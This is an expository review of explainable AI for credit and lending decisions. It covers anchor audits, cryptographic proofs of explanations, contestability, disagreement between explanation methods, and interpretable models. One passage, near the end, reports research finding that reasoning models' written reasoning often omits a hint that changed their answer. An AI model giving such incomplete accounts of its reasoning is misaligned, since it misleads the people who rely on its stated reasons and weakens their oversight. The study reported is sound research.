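Regions shrink quickly as features are added. If features are independent and evenly spread, a region that spans half the range of every feature contains half the population with one feature, one person in 1,024 with ten, and about one in a million with twenty. If a provider uses wider regions, a simple rule may no longer match the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with a population spread over three nested spheres, where people on the middle sphere get one decision and everyone else gets the other. For a person on the outer sphere, any rule that uses a weighted sum of features within a ball either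 gives the wrong decision for at least a sixth of the people in the ball or applies to at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features.

Suppose the examiner wants 200 people in a region, enough to measure an error rate of 5% to within about 1.5 points. In the sphere example, she would need at least 3.9 million cases if there are ten features and more than 230 billion if there are twenty.

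The spheres are an artificial worst case. Anchors on tables of data can do much better, because the method looks for rules that cover many people. The average anchor in the data on released prisoners covers 4.8% of cases, so about 4,200 cases would include 200 people in a region of that size. A regulator could obtain that many cases from a large lender. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that an examiner can audit anchors on tables with few features, and they are pessimistic mostly about data with many features, such as images. Passing an audit is still only a minimum requirement, because an explanation whose region contains only the applicant has no errors but is worthless.

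They conclude that an examiner usually needs more access to the model. Later work supports this but adds that access alone may not be enough. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate the average decision in the region around each person, the same task as checking anchors. They prove that this estimate can be impossible even for someone who knows the model completely. An anchor's precision is a share of real people, so it depends on who applies as well as on what the model does with them. An examiner who has the model therefore still needs data about the applicants. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that data and computing power can often make up for limited access to a model, but much less so when the examiner is looking for manipulation. A developer can easily change an output, but it is much harder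 to fake all the intermediate calculations that lead to it.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Providers often refuse to open their models because they regard them as trade secrets. That secrecy lets a provider make decisions with one model and explain them with another, or replace the model after an audit. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent both while keeping the model secret.

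The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights, and the lender can't later produce different weights that match it. When an applicant asks for a decision, the lender sends it with a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets her check that the lender calculated the explanation correctly from the committed weights, and it reveals nothing else about them.

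LIME relies on random artificial cases, so a dishonest lender could rerun it until it got an explanation it liked. In ExpProof, the applicant supplies a random number, the lender adds another that it committed to in advance, and the sum determines the artificial cases. To save time, the lender fits LIME's weights in the ordinary way, outside the proof, and then proves that their error is close to a lower limit that holds for any weights.

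Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three income and credit datasets with 14 to 23 features. The models were small, either neural networks with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six trees. With 300 artificial cases per explanation, the networks' proofs took up to a minute and a half to generate on a large server and 0.12 seconds to check. When an applicant is far from the threshold, every artificial case around them may get the same result, so a variant moves to the nearest point with the opposite decision before running LIME. Its proofs took almost five minutes to generate.

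These times would be acceptable for a loan decision, but proofs for much larger models take longer. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, say that existing proofs take hundreds of seconds for a single output of a model with billions of parameters. LIME needs hundreds of outputs. Their own method checks a sample of the calculation and takes milliseconds, but its security rests on statistical properties of neural networks instead of a full proof.

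A valid ExpProof proof shows that the lender used the settings it committed to, but the lender chose those settings. LIME's weights can depend on how widely it samples, as in the modified loan example, so a lender could commit to whichever width it preferred. The proof also doesn't show that the facts in the applicant's file are true, or that the explanation is informative in Günther and colleagues' sense.

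Yadav and colleagues themselves point to a more serious gap, which is that a lender can train a model to make biased decisions with harmless-looking explanations, and then honestly prove that the explanations are correct. Closing this gap requires a proof of how the lender trained the model. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used program that builds models from many decision trees. A valid *ZKBoost* proof shows that the lender knows a dataset from which the standard training procedure produces the committed model. This would expose a lender that tampered with the training procedure, but not one that tampered with the records before committing to them.

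### Recourse and contestation

Suppose the applicant has an explanation that she knows to be correct, and wants to use it to get the loan. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways she might do this, recourse and contestation. An applicant seeking recourse accepts that, as things stand, she would probably not repay. She wants to change her circumstances so that she gets the loan and can repay it. An applicant contesting the refusal believes that she would have repaid without any such change, and wants the decision corrected.

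Freiesleben and colleagues define a wrong decision by the lender's own standards, because people settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know in advance who will, so it sets a threshold, such as a 50% chance of repayment, and accepts that it will sometimes be wrong. It doesn't know the true chance either, so it uses a model to estimate it from whatever information it has on file. A decision can go wrong at each of these steps, which gives four levels of complaint, from strongest to weakest.

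| Level | What is wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid | Evidence the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features put her chance of repayment above the threshold | Wrong feature values; predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone very similar to her | A surprising counterfactual or anchor |
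| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone very similar to her | A surprising LIME weight |

The two lower levels do not justify reversing the decision to refuse her, since almost every model makes mistakes about some people. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that explanations can establish these levels when the recipient also uses a sound intuition about lending, and they give examples in which the explanations establish nothing more.

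One such intuition is that nearly identical people should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on the German credit records, and it rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 DM but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382 DM. At least one of those decisions looks wrong. LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight, which conflicts with another intuition, that asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances. The deep tree was a poor model, chosen to show such oddities. Its accuracy was about 68%, while approving every applicant would have been about 70% accurate.

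An anchor can conflict with someone's beliefs about what is a sufficient reason for a decision. A shallower tree refused everyone with a weak checking account who wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Someone might reasonably believe that good savings are enough to justify a loan of that length. Ten people in the training data were covered by this anchor and had good savings, so if that belief is sound, the tree was wrong about them. An applicant who is covered by the anchor but has no savings would then learn of mistakes in other people's cases rather than their own.

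### A worked counterexample

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a lender that scores applicants on a single feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1. An applicant's true chance of repaying equals x, and the lender wants to approve applicants whose chance is at least 50%. Its model is badly wrong because it estimates the chance as 2x below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x from 0.5 up, so its estimates rise until x reaches 0.5 and then fall.

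In the paper's example, the model refuses a loan to a person at 0.20 but would approve someone at 0.26, so 0.26 is a counterfactual. The person at 0.20 rightly suspects that two such similar people should get the same decision. But the correct decision is to refuse both, and the model's mistake is to approve the person at 0.26.

The same model can be used to construct the opposite case, with an applicant at 0.80 and a counterfactual at 0.74.

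| x | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.74 | 74% | 52% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% | Refuse | Approve |

The applicants at 0.20 and 0.80 get the same estimate and the same refusal, and each has a counterfactual 0.06 away. Only the applicant at 0.80 has been wronged. If she knows that a higher x is better, she can object that the lender would approve someone weaker than her. The lender can reply that approving the weaker person would be the mistake, and the explanation doesn't refute this.

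LIME does no better. For a person at 0.60, it correctly reports that the model's estimate falls by 2 points for every point that x rises, although the true chance goes up. So the estimates are wrong, but the model rightly approves everyone within 0.1 of this person.

These results are about what an explanation can prove. A strange counterfactual is still a reason to look more closely, and a lender that cares about its reputation might review the file. Freiesleben and colleagues also leave out discrimination complaints, where an explanation can matter more. If a counterfactual shows that changing only an applicant's sex would reverse her refusal, she has direct evidence that her sex affected the model's decision. But a lender that can choose which counterfactual to send has an incentive to send a different one.

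### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision, and argue that European data protection law already entitles people to much of it. They assume that the lender wants to find its mistakes, though they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial. A lender loses little money by turning away one good customer, but admitting a flaw in the model could invite complaints from thousands of other applicants.

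**Wrong feature values** are the hardest errors for a lender to dismiss. A credit file may list the same debt twice or include a court judgment against someone with the same name. If the applicant proves the correct values and the model approves her with them, the lender can defend the refusal only by disputing its own model. But the correction has to change the result. In the original loan example, removing the missed payment did not, though it would have if the applicant's savings had been 2 instead of 1, because her score would have risen from 7 to 10.

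To use this evidence, she has to see what the lender has on file, including records she didn't supply, but she doesn't need an explanation of the model. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to try a limited number of alternative inputs. If a lender objects that this exposes the model, it could run the corrected file itself and report the result, which reveals only one output. A commitment like the one in ExpProof could assure her that the lender had used the same model both times.

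**Neglected overruling evidence** consists of facts that the model has no feature for. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces dated drafts of her essay. A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a new job. She needs to know which features the model used, so that she doesn't offer something already included, and she needs a person at the lender who will consider the contract. The model can't process it, so she has to argue how much it should change the estimate. The lender will expect applicants to send only evidence that helps them, so it may give that evidence less weight.

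Freiesleben and colleagues argue that lenders should accept such evidence, and offer a proof that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average when it has more features. The proof holds for a lender that approves anyone more likely than not to repay, but can fail for a more cautious one. Suppose a lender requires a 92% chance of repayment and has a group of applicants who each appear to have a 95% chance. With no further evidence, it approves them all and is wrong about the 5% who default. If new evidence shows that half of them are certain to repay and the other half have a 90% chance, the lender refuses the second half. Since 90% of those applicants would have repaid, it wrongly refuses 45% of the whole group. The lender may still be better off, because a default costs it much more than a lost customer. The general case for considering more evidence is therefore that it reduces the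 lender's costs, which can happen even when more people are wrongly refused.

**Predictive multiplicity** occurs when equally well-supported models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but treat some individuals differently. (The whole collection of such models is called the Rashomon set.) Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

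chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

where the chance is over which model the lender happens to end up with. The reason is simple. If 30 out of 100 models approve an applicant and 70 refuse her, then either the 30 or the 70 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

This supports an applicant less than it may appear to. The disagreement shows that her refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model, but a lender could answer that by letting all the models vote, and with 30 approvals she would still lose. The bound does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If she should be refused, the 30 models that approve her are mistaken and the lender's model is correct. The bound can never exceed one half, and it is also 30% for a refused applicant whom 70 of the models would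 approve, although that applicant has a much better complaint.

The lender would also have a reasonable reply when all the estimates are close to the threshold, for example between 48% and 52%. It could say that it has to draw the line somewhere and that some applicants will always fall near it. If the estimates range from 20% to 80%, some models put her far below the threshold and others far above it, so the lender has much less basis for refusing her without a closer look.

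Applicants can't produce this evidence because they have neither the training data nor the lender's methods. The lender would have to train the additional models, and it could influence how much they disagree by deciding which choices to vary. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the models at random from all the plausible, high-performing ones, without regard to the individual applicant. Small samples also understate disagreement. If the full collection is evenly split over an applicant, the true bound is 50%, but a lender that trains only two models will find 25% on average, and half the time it will find no disagreement.

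## Experiments in which explanations disagree or mislead

A lender's arbitrary training choices can change who gets a loan. They can also change the explanation without changing the decision, and so can the choice of explanation method. Bordt and colleagues argue against post-hoc explanations in disputes on these grounds. A provider that wants to avoid a challenge, they argue, can choose among many explanations that an expert would accept, without falsifying anything.

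### Choosing among defensible explanations

Bordt and colleagues start from the claim that a complicated model has no single true explanation that a provider could depart from. Part of the problem is that an explanation method can refer only to the features in the data. If smoking caused a patient's disease but the records contain only age and blood pressure, the method may point to age.

Even within those features, there is no single way to divide the credit for a decision. LIME and SHAP divide it differently, and a third approach is to retrain the model without a feature and see what changes. An expert can rule out methods that ignore the model, but has no standard for deciding which of the rest is more correct. Bordt and colleagues compare this to asking which of two ways of clustering data is right.

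A provider can therefore choose the method, its settings, the exact model, and the data that some methods use for comparison. The loan example showed how much the comparison data can matter. Bordt and colleagues tested the other three choices on standard public datasets.

In one experiment, researchers trained a set of boosted decision trees on American census records from 1994. The model used 12 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with 87% accuracy. The researchers then compared four methods of explaining its prediction for one person. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked capital gains first. For other people, the methods sometimes gave very similar results.

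On diabetes records with ten features, a linear regression and a random forest had similar accuracy (71% and 74%) and agreed on 94% of their predictions. But their SHAP explanations could differ noticeably even when both models made the same prediction for a patient.

Counterfactuals gave providers even more choice over what to report. On the German credit records, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals under an ordinary black-box model. When Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from boosted trees, fewer than half also changed the decision of a logistic regression with similar accuracy. On breast cancer data, a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest had none. A provider using that random forest could truthfully report that changing any one feature would not have altered the result.

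Two models are supposed to have different SHAP explanations, since SHAP describes the model and not the world. But this doesn't help the recipient, because the provider chose the model and can defend either choice by pointing to its accuracy.

In another test, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression on the breast cancer data after replacing the diagnoses with random ones. Its accuracy was 36%, against 96% for the model trained on the real diagnoses, yet the SHAP charts of the two were hard to tell apart. SHAP may have described both models correctly, but the result means that a plausible-looking chart is no evidence that a model has learned anything.

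The comparisons of feature shares are mostly charts of individual cases. For their supplementary charts, Bordt and colleagues used the first people in each test set rather than picking extreme examples, but they did not calculate the average disagreement. Their results show that a provider can choose between explanations, but are weaker evidence of how much it would gain from choosing in a typical case.

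### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured disagreement more systematically in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said two methods disagreed when they picked different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Almost none compared the numbers the methods assigned to features, because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

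Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is

(number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts only the features that appear in the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign in both.

In the original loan formula, the gradient is 2 for income, 1 for savings and −3 for missed payments, while the applicant's SHAP shares are −2, −1 and −3. With k = 3, feature agreement and rank agreement are both perfect, but sign agreement is only one third. The signs differ for income and savings because SHAP compares her with the average applicant, whereas the gradient measures the effect of increasing each feature. Both explanations are correct, so some of the measured disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

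Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants, with seven features and the risk group that COMPAS had assigned to each. On these records, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a case. Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient for each feature by the feature's value, consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients. But the methods in one pair consistently disagreed with those in the other.

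Practitioners use all these methods to find out which features mattered most, and the rankings conflicted too, so differences in the questions the methods answer do not fully explain the disagreement. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing, and calculated the SHAP values for this dataset exactly.

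Feature agreement looked somewhat better, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average.

Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit records, which have 20 features, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. In news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

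### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities. Each person saw five pairs, all for predictions about defendants. The researchers picked the pairs to cover various levels of agreement. For each pair, participants could choose one explanation or answer that it depends. In 68% of responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

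When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 67% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input 7% of the time. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Only the second reason concerns the particular case, and intuition is a poor guide to a model that may be behaving strangely.

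Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they handled disagreements between explanations at work. Their headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know what to do, is based on the 14 people who said they had encountered such disagreements. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring which explanation matched the model better.

These specialists had good reason to look for the best explanation. A judge or an applicant is unlikely to do better, and usually sees only the explanation the provider selected. If people trust explanations that match their intuition, a provider can pick one that matches it.

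Checking that several explanations agree would make it harder for a provider to mislead people, but it would not be a reliable safeguard. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models in a way that lets the developer control how much explanation methods disagree, to spare users confusion. In a dispute, though, agreement between methods is weaker evidence if the provider could have trained the model to produce it.

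### Disagreement about what counts as faithful

Researchers have proposed many criteria for measuring an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it matches the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these criteria can contradict each other, so measuring faithfulness may not settle which of two conflicting explanations matches the model better.

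They construct a model with four features that gives a case a score of 20. Removing the first feature alone lowers the score by 12, and removing the second, third or fourth alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations assign different weights to the features, and three published criteria judge them:

- Infidelity compares the weights with what happens when the features change, here by removing one at a time, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
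- Sufficiency keeps only the two features with the highest weights and measures how much of the score disappears. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes those two features and measures how much of the score disappears. Higher is better.

| Weights | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
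| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation ranks best on each criterion. The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature, but it ranks last on the other two criteria. The features in this model interact, so features 1 and 2 produce a score of only 1 on their own, and removing both lowers the score less than removing features 3 and 4.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be judged only after someone decides what it means. A list of two features might mean that the decision depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it. The eight criteria they analyze test different claims of this sort, so the right criterion depends on what the explanation is for. Their example proves that the criteria can conflict, but they did not measure how often this happens on real models.

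American lenders must give applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with a version of Shapley values that compares the applicant with an approved profile. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit cards add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 points each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the card figure alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed item. If the card figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

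Ranking each factor by the effect of removing it alone would fix this case but fail if the 4 points applied when either problem was present. Removing one problem would then change nothing, so neither would make the list. Shanklin and colleagues offer no general rule, but they recommend that whoever evaluates an explanation state which criterion they used and why. Otherwise, a provider can choose both the explanation and the test used to judge it.

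### Testing explanations or testing decisions

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are redundant for an examiner who can check whether they relate to the model. To check them, she needs to submit cases of her own and see both the decisions and the explanations, and with that access she can test the decisions directly. If she suspects sex discrimination, for instance, she can submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex, or compare approval rates on data she has chosen. Since the provider selects the explanations, she loses little by ignoring them.

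With the source code and training data, she could confirm that the provider ran a standard method with sensible settings, but she could not tell whether the explanation is the right one. She also could not easily object to the design of a neural network that performs well on the provider's data, although a different design would have produced different explanations. Given enough staff and time, she could retrain the model and run her own tests, but she would again be examining the model and not the provider's explanations.

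The argument is strongest when an examiner has unlimited queries and is looking for a pattern across many people, and weaker when queries are scarce. Checking a counterfactual takes one query, while finding one may take thousands, so an explanation can save an examiner many queries even if she doesn't trust its source. The argument also assumes that checking an explanation requires queries, an assumption that has weakened since 2022. Yadav and colleagues' cryptographic proofs let an applicant check a LIME explanation without queries, but the provider still chooses the method and the model, which is Bordt and colleagues' main complaint. Bordt and colleagues do not claim that queries can settle every legal question about a model.

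### Harmless explanations for discriminating models

So far the provider has only selected among honest explanations. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) also report experiments that produced harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations for models that discriminate. They regard this as a permanent limit on what post-hoc explanations can certify, not just a flaw in particular software.

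Some post-hoc explanation methods feed the model altered cases, many of them unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The model's outputs for these cases still count toward the explanation, which can therefore give a wrong impression of how the model treats real people.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, propose a method that avoids altered cases. It needs only a record of real cases and the decisions they received. From these it learns a base value G and one function f for each feature, such that for any set J of known features

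decision ≈ F(G + Σ f(feature))

where the sum runs over the features in J, and F converts the total into a probability. During training, the software hides features at random, so the functions have to give a reasonable estimate from whatever is left. A feature's importance for a person is the value of its function, which represents how much learning that fact should change one's guess about the decision.

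Rawal and colleagues tested the method on models that an earlier research team had designed to decide by race or gender and to mislead LIME or SHAP. They used the COMPAS and German credit records and a dataset on crime in American communities, with one or two harmless features to draw attention away from race or gender. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked race or gender first.

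| Data | Misleading features | LIME | Rule of Thumb, same model | SHAP | Rule of Thumb, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS | 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS | 2 | 0.3% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Communities and crime | 1 | 0% | 89.5% | 4% | 90.5% |
| Communities and crime | 2 | 0% | 91% | 1% | 90% |

The very large difference supports the diagnosis that unrealistic cases are the weak point, but it does not justify the paper's broader claim that the method is invulnerable to adversarial attacks. The models all came from one published attack aimed at LIME and SHAP, and nobody in these experiments tried to mislead Rule of Thumb. The models also followed a simple rule based on a single sensitive feature, which is easy for a method that adds up one function per feature.

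Such a method can miss discrimination that depends on a combination of features. For example, model A from the earlier table approves people who have exactly one of two yes-or-no features. Knowing either feature alone does not change the odds of approval, so Rule of Thumb would assign both an importance of zero, although together they determine every decision.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The method measures how well a feature predicts the decision, and a feature can predict the decision without being used to make it. If a lender considers only income, and income differs between ethnic groups, the method may assign some importance to ethnicity. That could be a good reason to investigate the lender, but it would not prove that the lender used ethnicity.

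### Explaining a model nobody can query

Rule of Thumb works from past decisions, so it suits examiners who cannot submit their own cases. Their usual alternative is to train a second model to imitate the one they are examining, then explain the second model. The Markup, an American news organization, did this in 2021 to study how Amazon ranks products. It applied SHAP to a random forest and found that the most important feature was whether Amazon owned the brand.

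Rawal and colleagues compared five imitations, including The Markup's, with accuracies between 69% and 72%. All five ranked Amazon's ownership of the brand as the most important feature, so the main finding held up. The order of the other features varied between imitations, which would give Amazon grounds to dispute anything beyond the main finding.

Rule of Thumb also ranked the brand as the most important feature, often followed by whether Amazon itself sold the product. Two of the three logistic regressions in Rawal and colleagues' supplementary figures also gave that feature the second-largest weight, although they present the result as something the imitations had hidden. The new method's main contribution is that Amazon could no longer blame the choice of imitation.

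### Reasons that language models give

Rawal and colleagues also applied several methods to a language model that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts. They compared the passages each method highlighted with those law students had marked as important. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, Rule of Thumb reached 0.77, SHAP 0.74, Integrated Gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62. They acknowledge that this measures agreement with the students and not necessarily the quality of the explanation. The two can differ because the model may have relied on passages that no lawyer would consider.

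A language model can also write out reasons for its own answer. Reasons it writes after answering are a post-hoc explanation, and even reasoning it writes beforehand may leave out factors that influenced the answer. Readers easily find fluent reasons intuitive, so someone has to test those reasons against the model's behavior.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the answer, and examined the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer to the suggested one. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

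Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer be typical. The hints were also artificial, and an explanation that omits one may still give other reasons that influenced the answer. But the omitted hint had changed the answer, and a person contesting a decision would most want to know about such a factor. The researchers could detect the omission only because they could ask the question again without the hint. Someone who receives a single answer with its reasons can't run that test, and the test reveals the hint's influence whether or not anyone reads the reasons.

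## How interpretable models are built, and why accurate ones often exist

If an explanation can omit the factor that changed a decision, one remedy is to look for better explanations. Rudin instead proposes using models that need no separate explanation, which is practical only if such models can be accurate.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that if an explanation reproduced the black box's decision for every possible person, the organization could discard the black box and use the explanation, which is simpler. So if the organization still needs the black box, the explanation must be wrong about somebody. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and the person who receives it can't tell whether it is wrong about her.

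This objection is strongest against explanations that are themselves models, such as a surrogate model or LIME's weighted sum. A counterfactual describes only one person's case, so "an income of 6 would have led to approval" can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin objects that many other explanations leave out too much. Her example is heat maps that mark the parts of a photograph an image classifier relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

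As with Rule of Thumb, an explanation can match a model's decisions while including a feature the model never uses. Rudin's example is an explanation that refers to race but closely matches a risk score based on age and criminal record.

Rudin argues that, for tables of data with meaningful features, a readable model need not predict less well than other models, though many people assume it must. A well-known chart of the supposed trade-off, from a 2016 funding announcement by the American defense research agency DARPA, has no scale on its axes and plots no data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

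Complicated models also give clerks more chances to make mistakes. If 1% of entries are wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, while a form with three entries has a 3% chance.

Rudin doubts that companies will switch to interpretable models voluntarily, since nobody will pay per prediction for a rule they can memorize. She therefore suggests two laws. The stronger one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would make anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A company could undermine the weaker law by putting little effort into the interpretable model, as Rudin observes researchers already do with the methods they compare with their own, so an outsider would need the data to repeat the comparison.

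Her conclusion is milder than her title. She accepts that some high-stakes decisions may require a black box, although she had not come across such a case. She asks policymakers to reject black boxes unless someone has seriously tried to build an interpretable model.

### Doubts about interpretability as a goal

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2019) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as decisions that are justified or don't discriminate. If an organization can achieve those aims another way, Krishnan sees no reason to insist on interpretability.

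Bordt and colleagues' point that an examiner can directly test decisions supports Krishnan's argument. But applicants can't run such tests unless the lender publishes a model whose output they can calculate themselves, so her argument is stronger for regulators than for applicants.

Other critics object that nobody knows how to measure readability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

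Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, give an example of a formula that is short but easy to misread. It estimates a child's age from standardized height and weight:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

The negative weight term seems to imply that heavier children are younger, although in these data they are older. The sign is negative because height and weight rise together, and the weight term corrects for the height term's overestimate. Someone who reads the height term first has a rough model that the weight term improves, while someone who reads the weight term first starts with a model that is worse than none. Bertsimas and colleagues use such reading steps to define a family of interpretability measures. They use these measures to calculate how much accuracy is lost by using a more readable model, though someone still has to choose which measure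 to apply.

Rudin agrees that there is no all-purpose definition of interpretability and wants each field to develop its own. This would make her stronger law hard to enforce, because a company could always deny that the rival model was interpretable. A dispute over a single decision calls for a narrower test, which is whether the recipient can redo the calculation with her own facts and get the same result. A scorecard with five items passes that test, but the recipient may still not understand why an item gets the points it does, as the formula for children's ages shows.

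### Rule lists and decision trees

To train a rule list or a small decision tree, a computer searches for the model f that minimizes

share of training cases that f gets wrong + λ × size of f

where size is the number of rules in a list or of leaves in a tree. The number λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up for simplicity. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to earn its place. A list of three rules that gets 34% of cases wrong has a cost of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, so it beats a list of ten rules that gets 30% wrong and costs 0.40.

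Finding the best model is hard because there are so many candidates. With 200 possible conditions, there are about 59 trillion ordered lists of six. Older programs took shortcuts. CART, a decision tree program from 1984, splits the data using the single most useful question, then repeats this within each part without revisiting earlier choices. This can fail on a pattern like model A from the earlier table, because CART evaluates questions one at a time and neither feature predicts anything by itself. Rudin says such shortcuts may produce a model with 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

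*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, a program that finds the best rule list without examining every candidate. The best list is the one with the lowest score, which is the share of cases it gets wrong plus a small penalty for each rule. CORELS builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, and calculates the lowest score that any completed version of an unfinished list could have. Later rules can't correct the mistakes of earlier ones, because the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per rule, the best list so far scores 0.37, and an unfinished list of four rules already gets 34% of all cases wrong. Every list that begins with those four rules will score at least 0.38, so the program discards them all at once.

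Two other shortcuts are just as safe. A rule that applies to fewer than 1% of cases can't correct 1% of them, so the program drops it. If two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, the program continues only with the more accurate one. When no candidates are left, the program has proved that its list is the best. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes.

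Such a proof could be useful in a dispute. If a company claims that no short rule list fits its data well, an examiner with the data can check the claim. The proof covers only the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ, so she would still have to test the list on new cases.

The same approach works for decision trees. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that current programs can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets. She argues that people who compared black boxes with CART's trees tested an old program rather than what decision trees can do.

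### Scorecards and additive models

Rudin reproduces a scorecard that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A program called RiskSLIM chose both the items and the points.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
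| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

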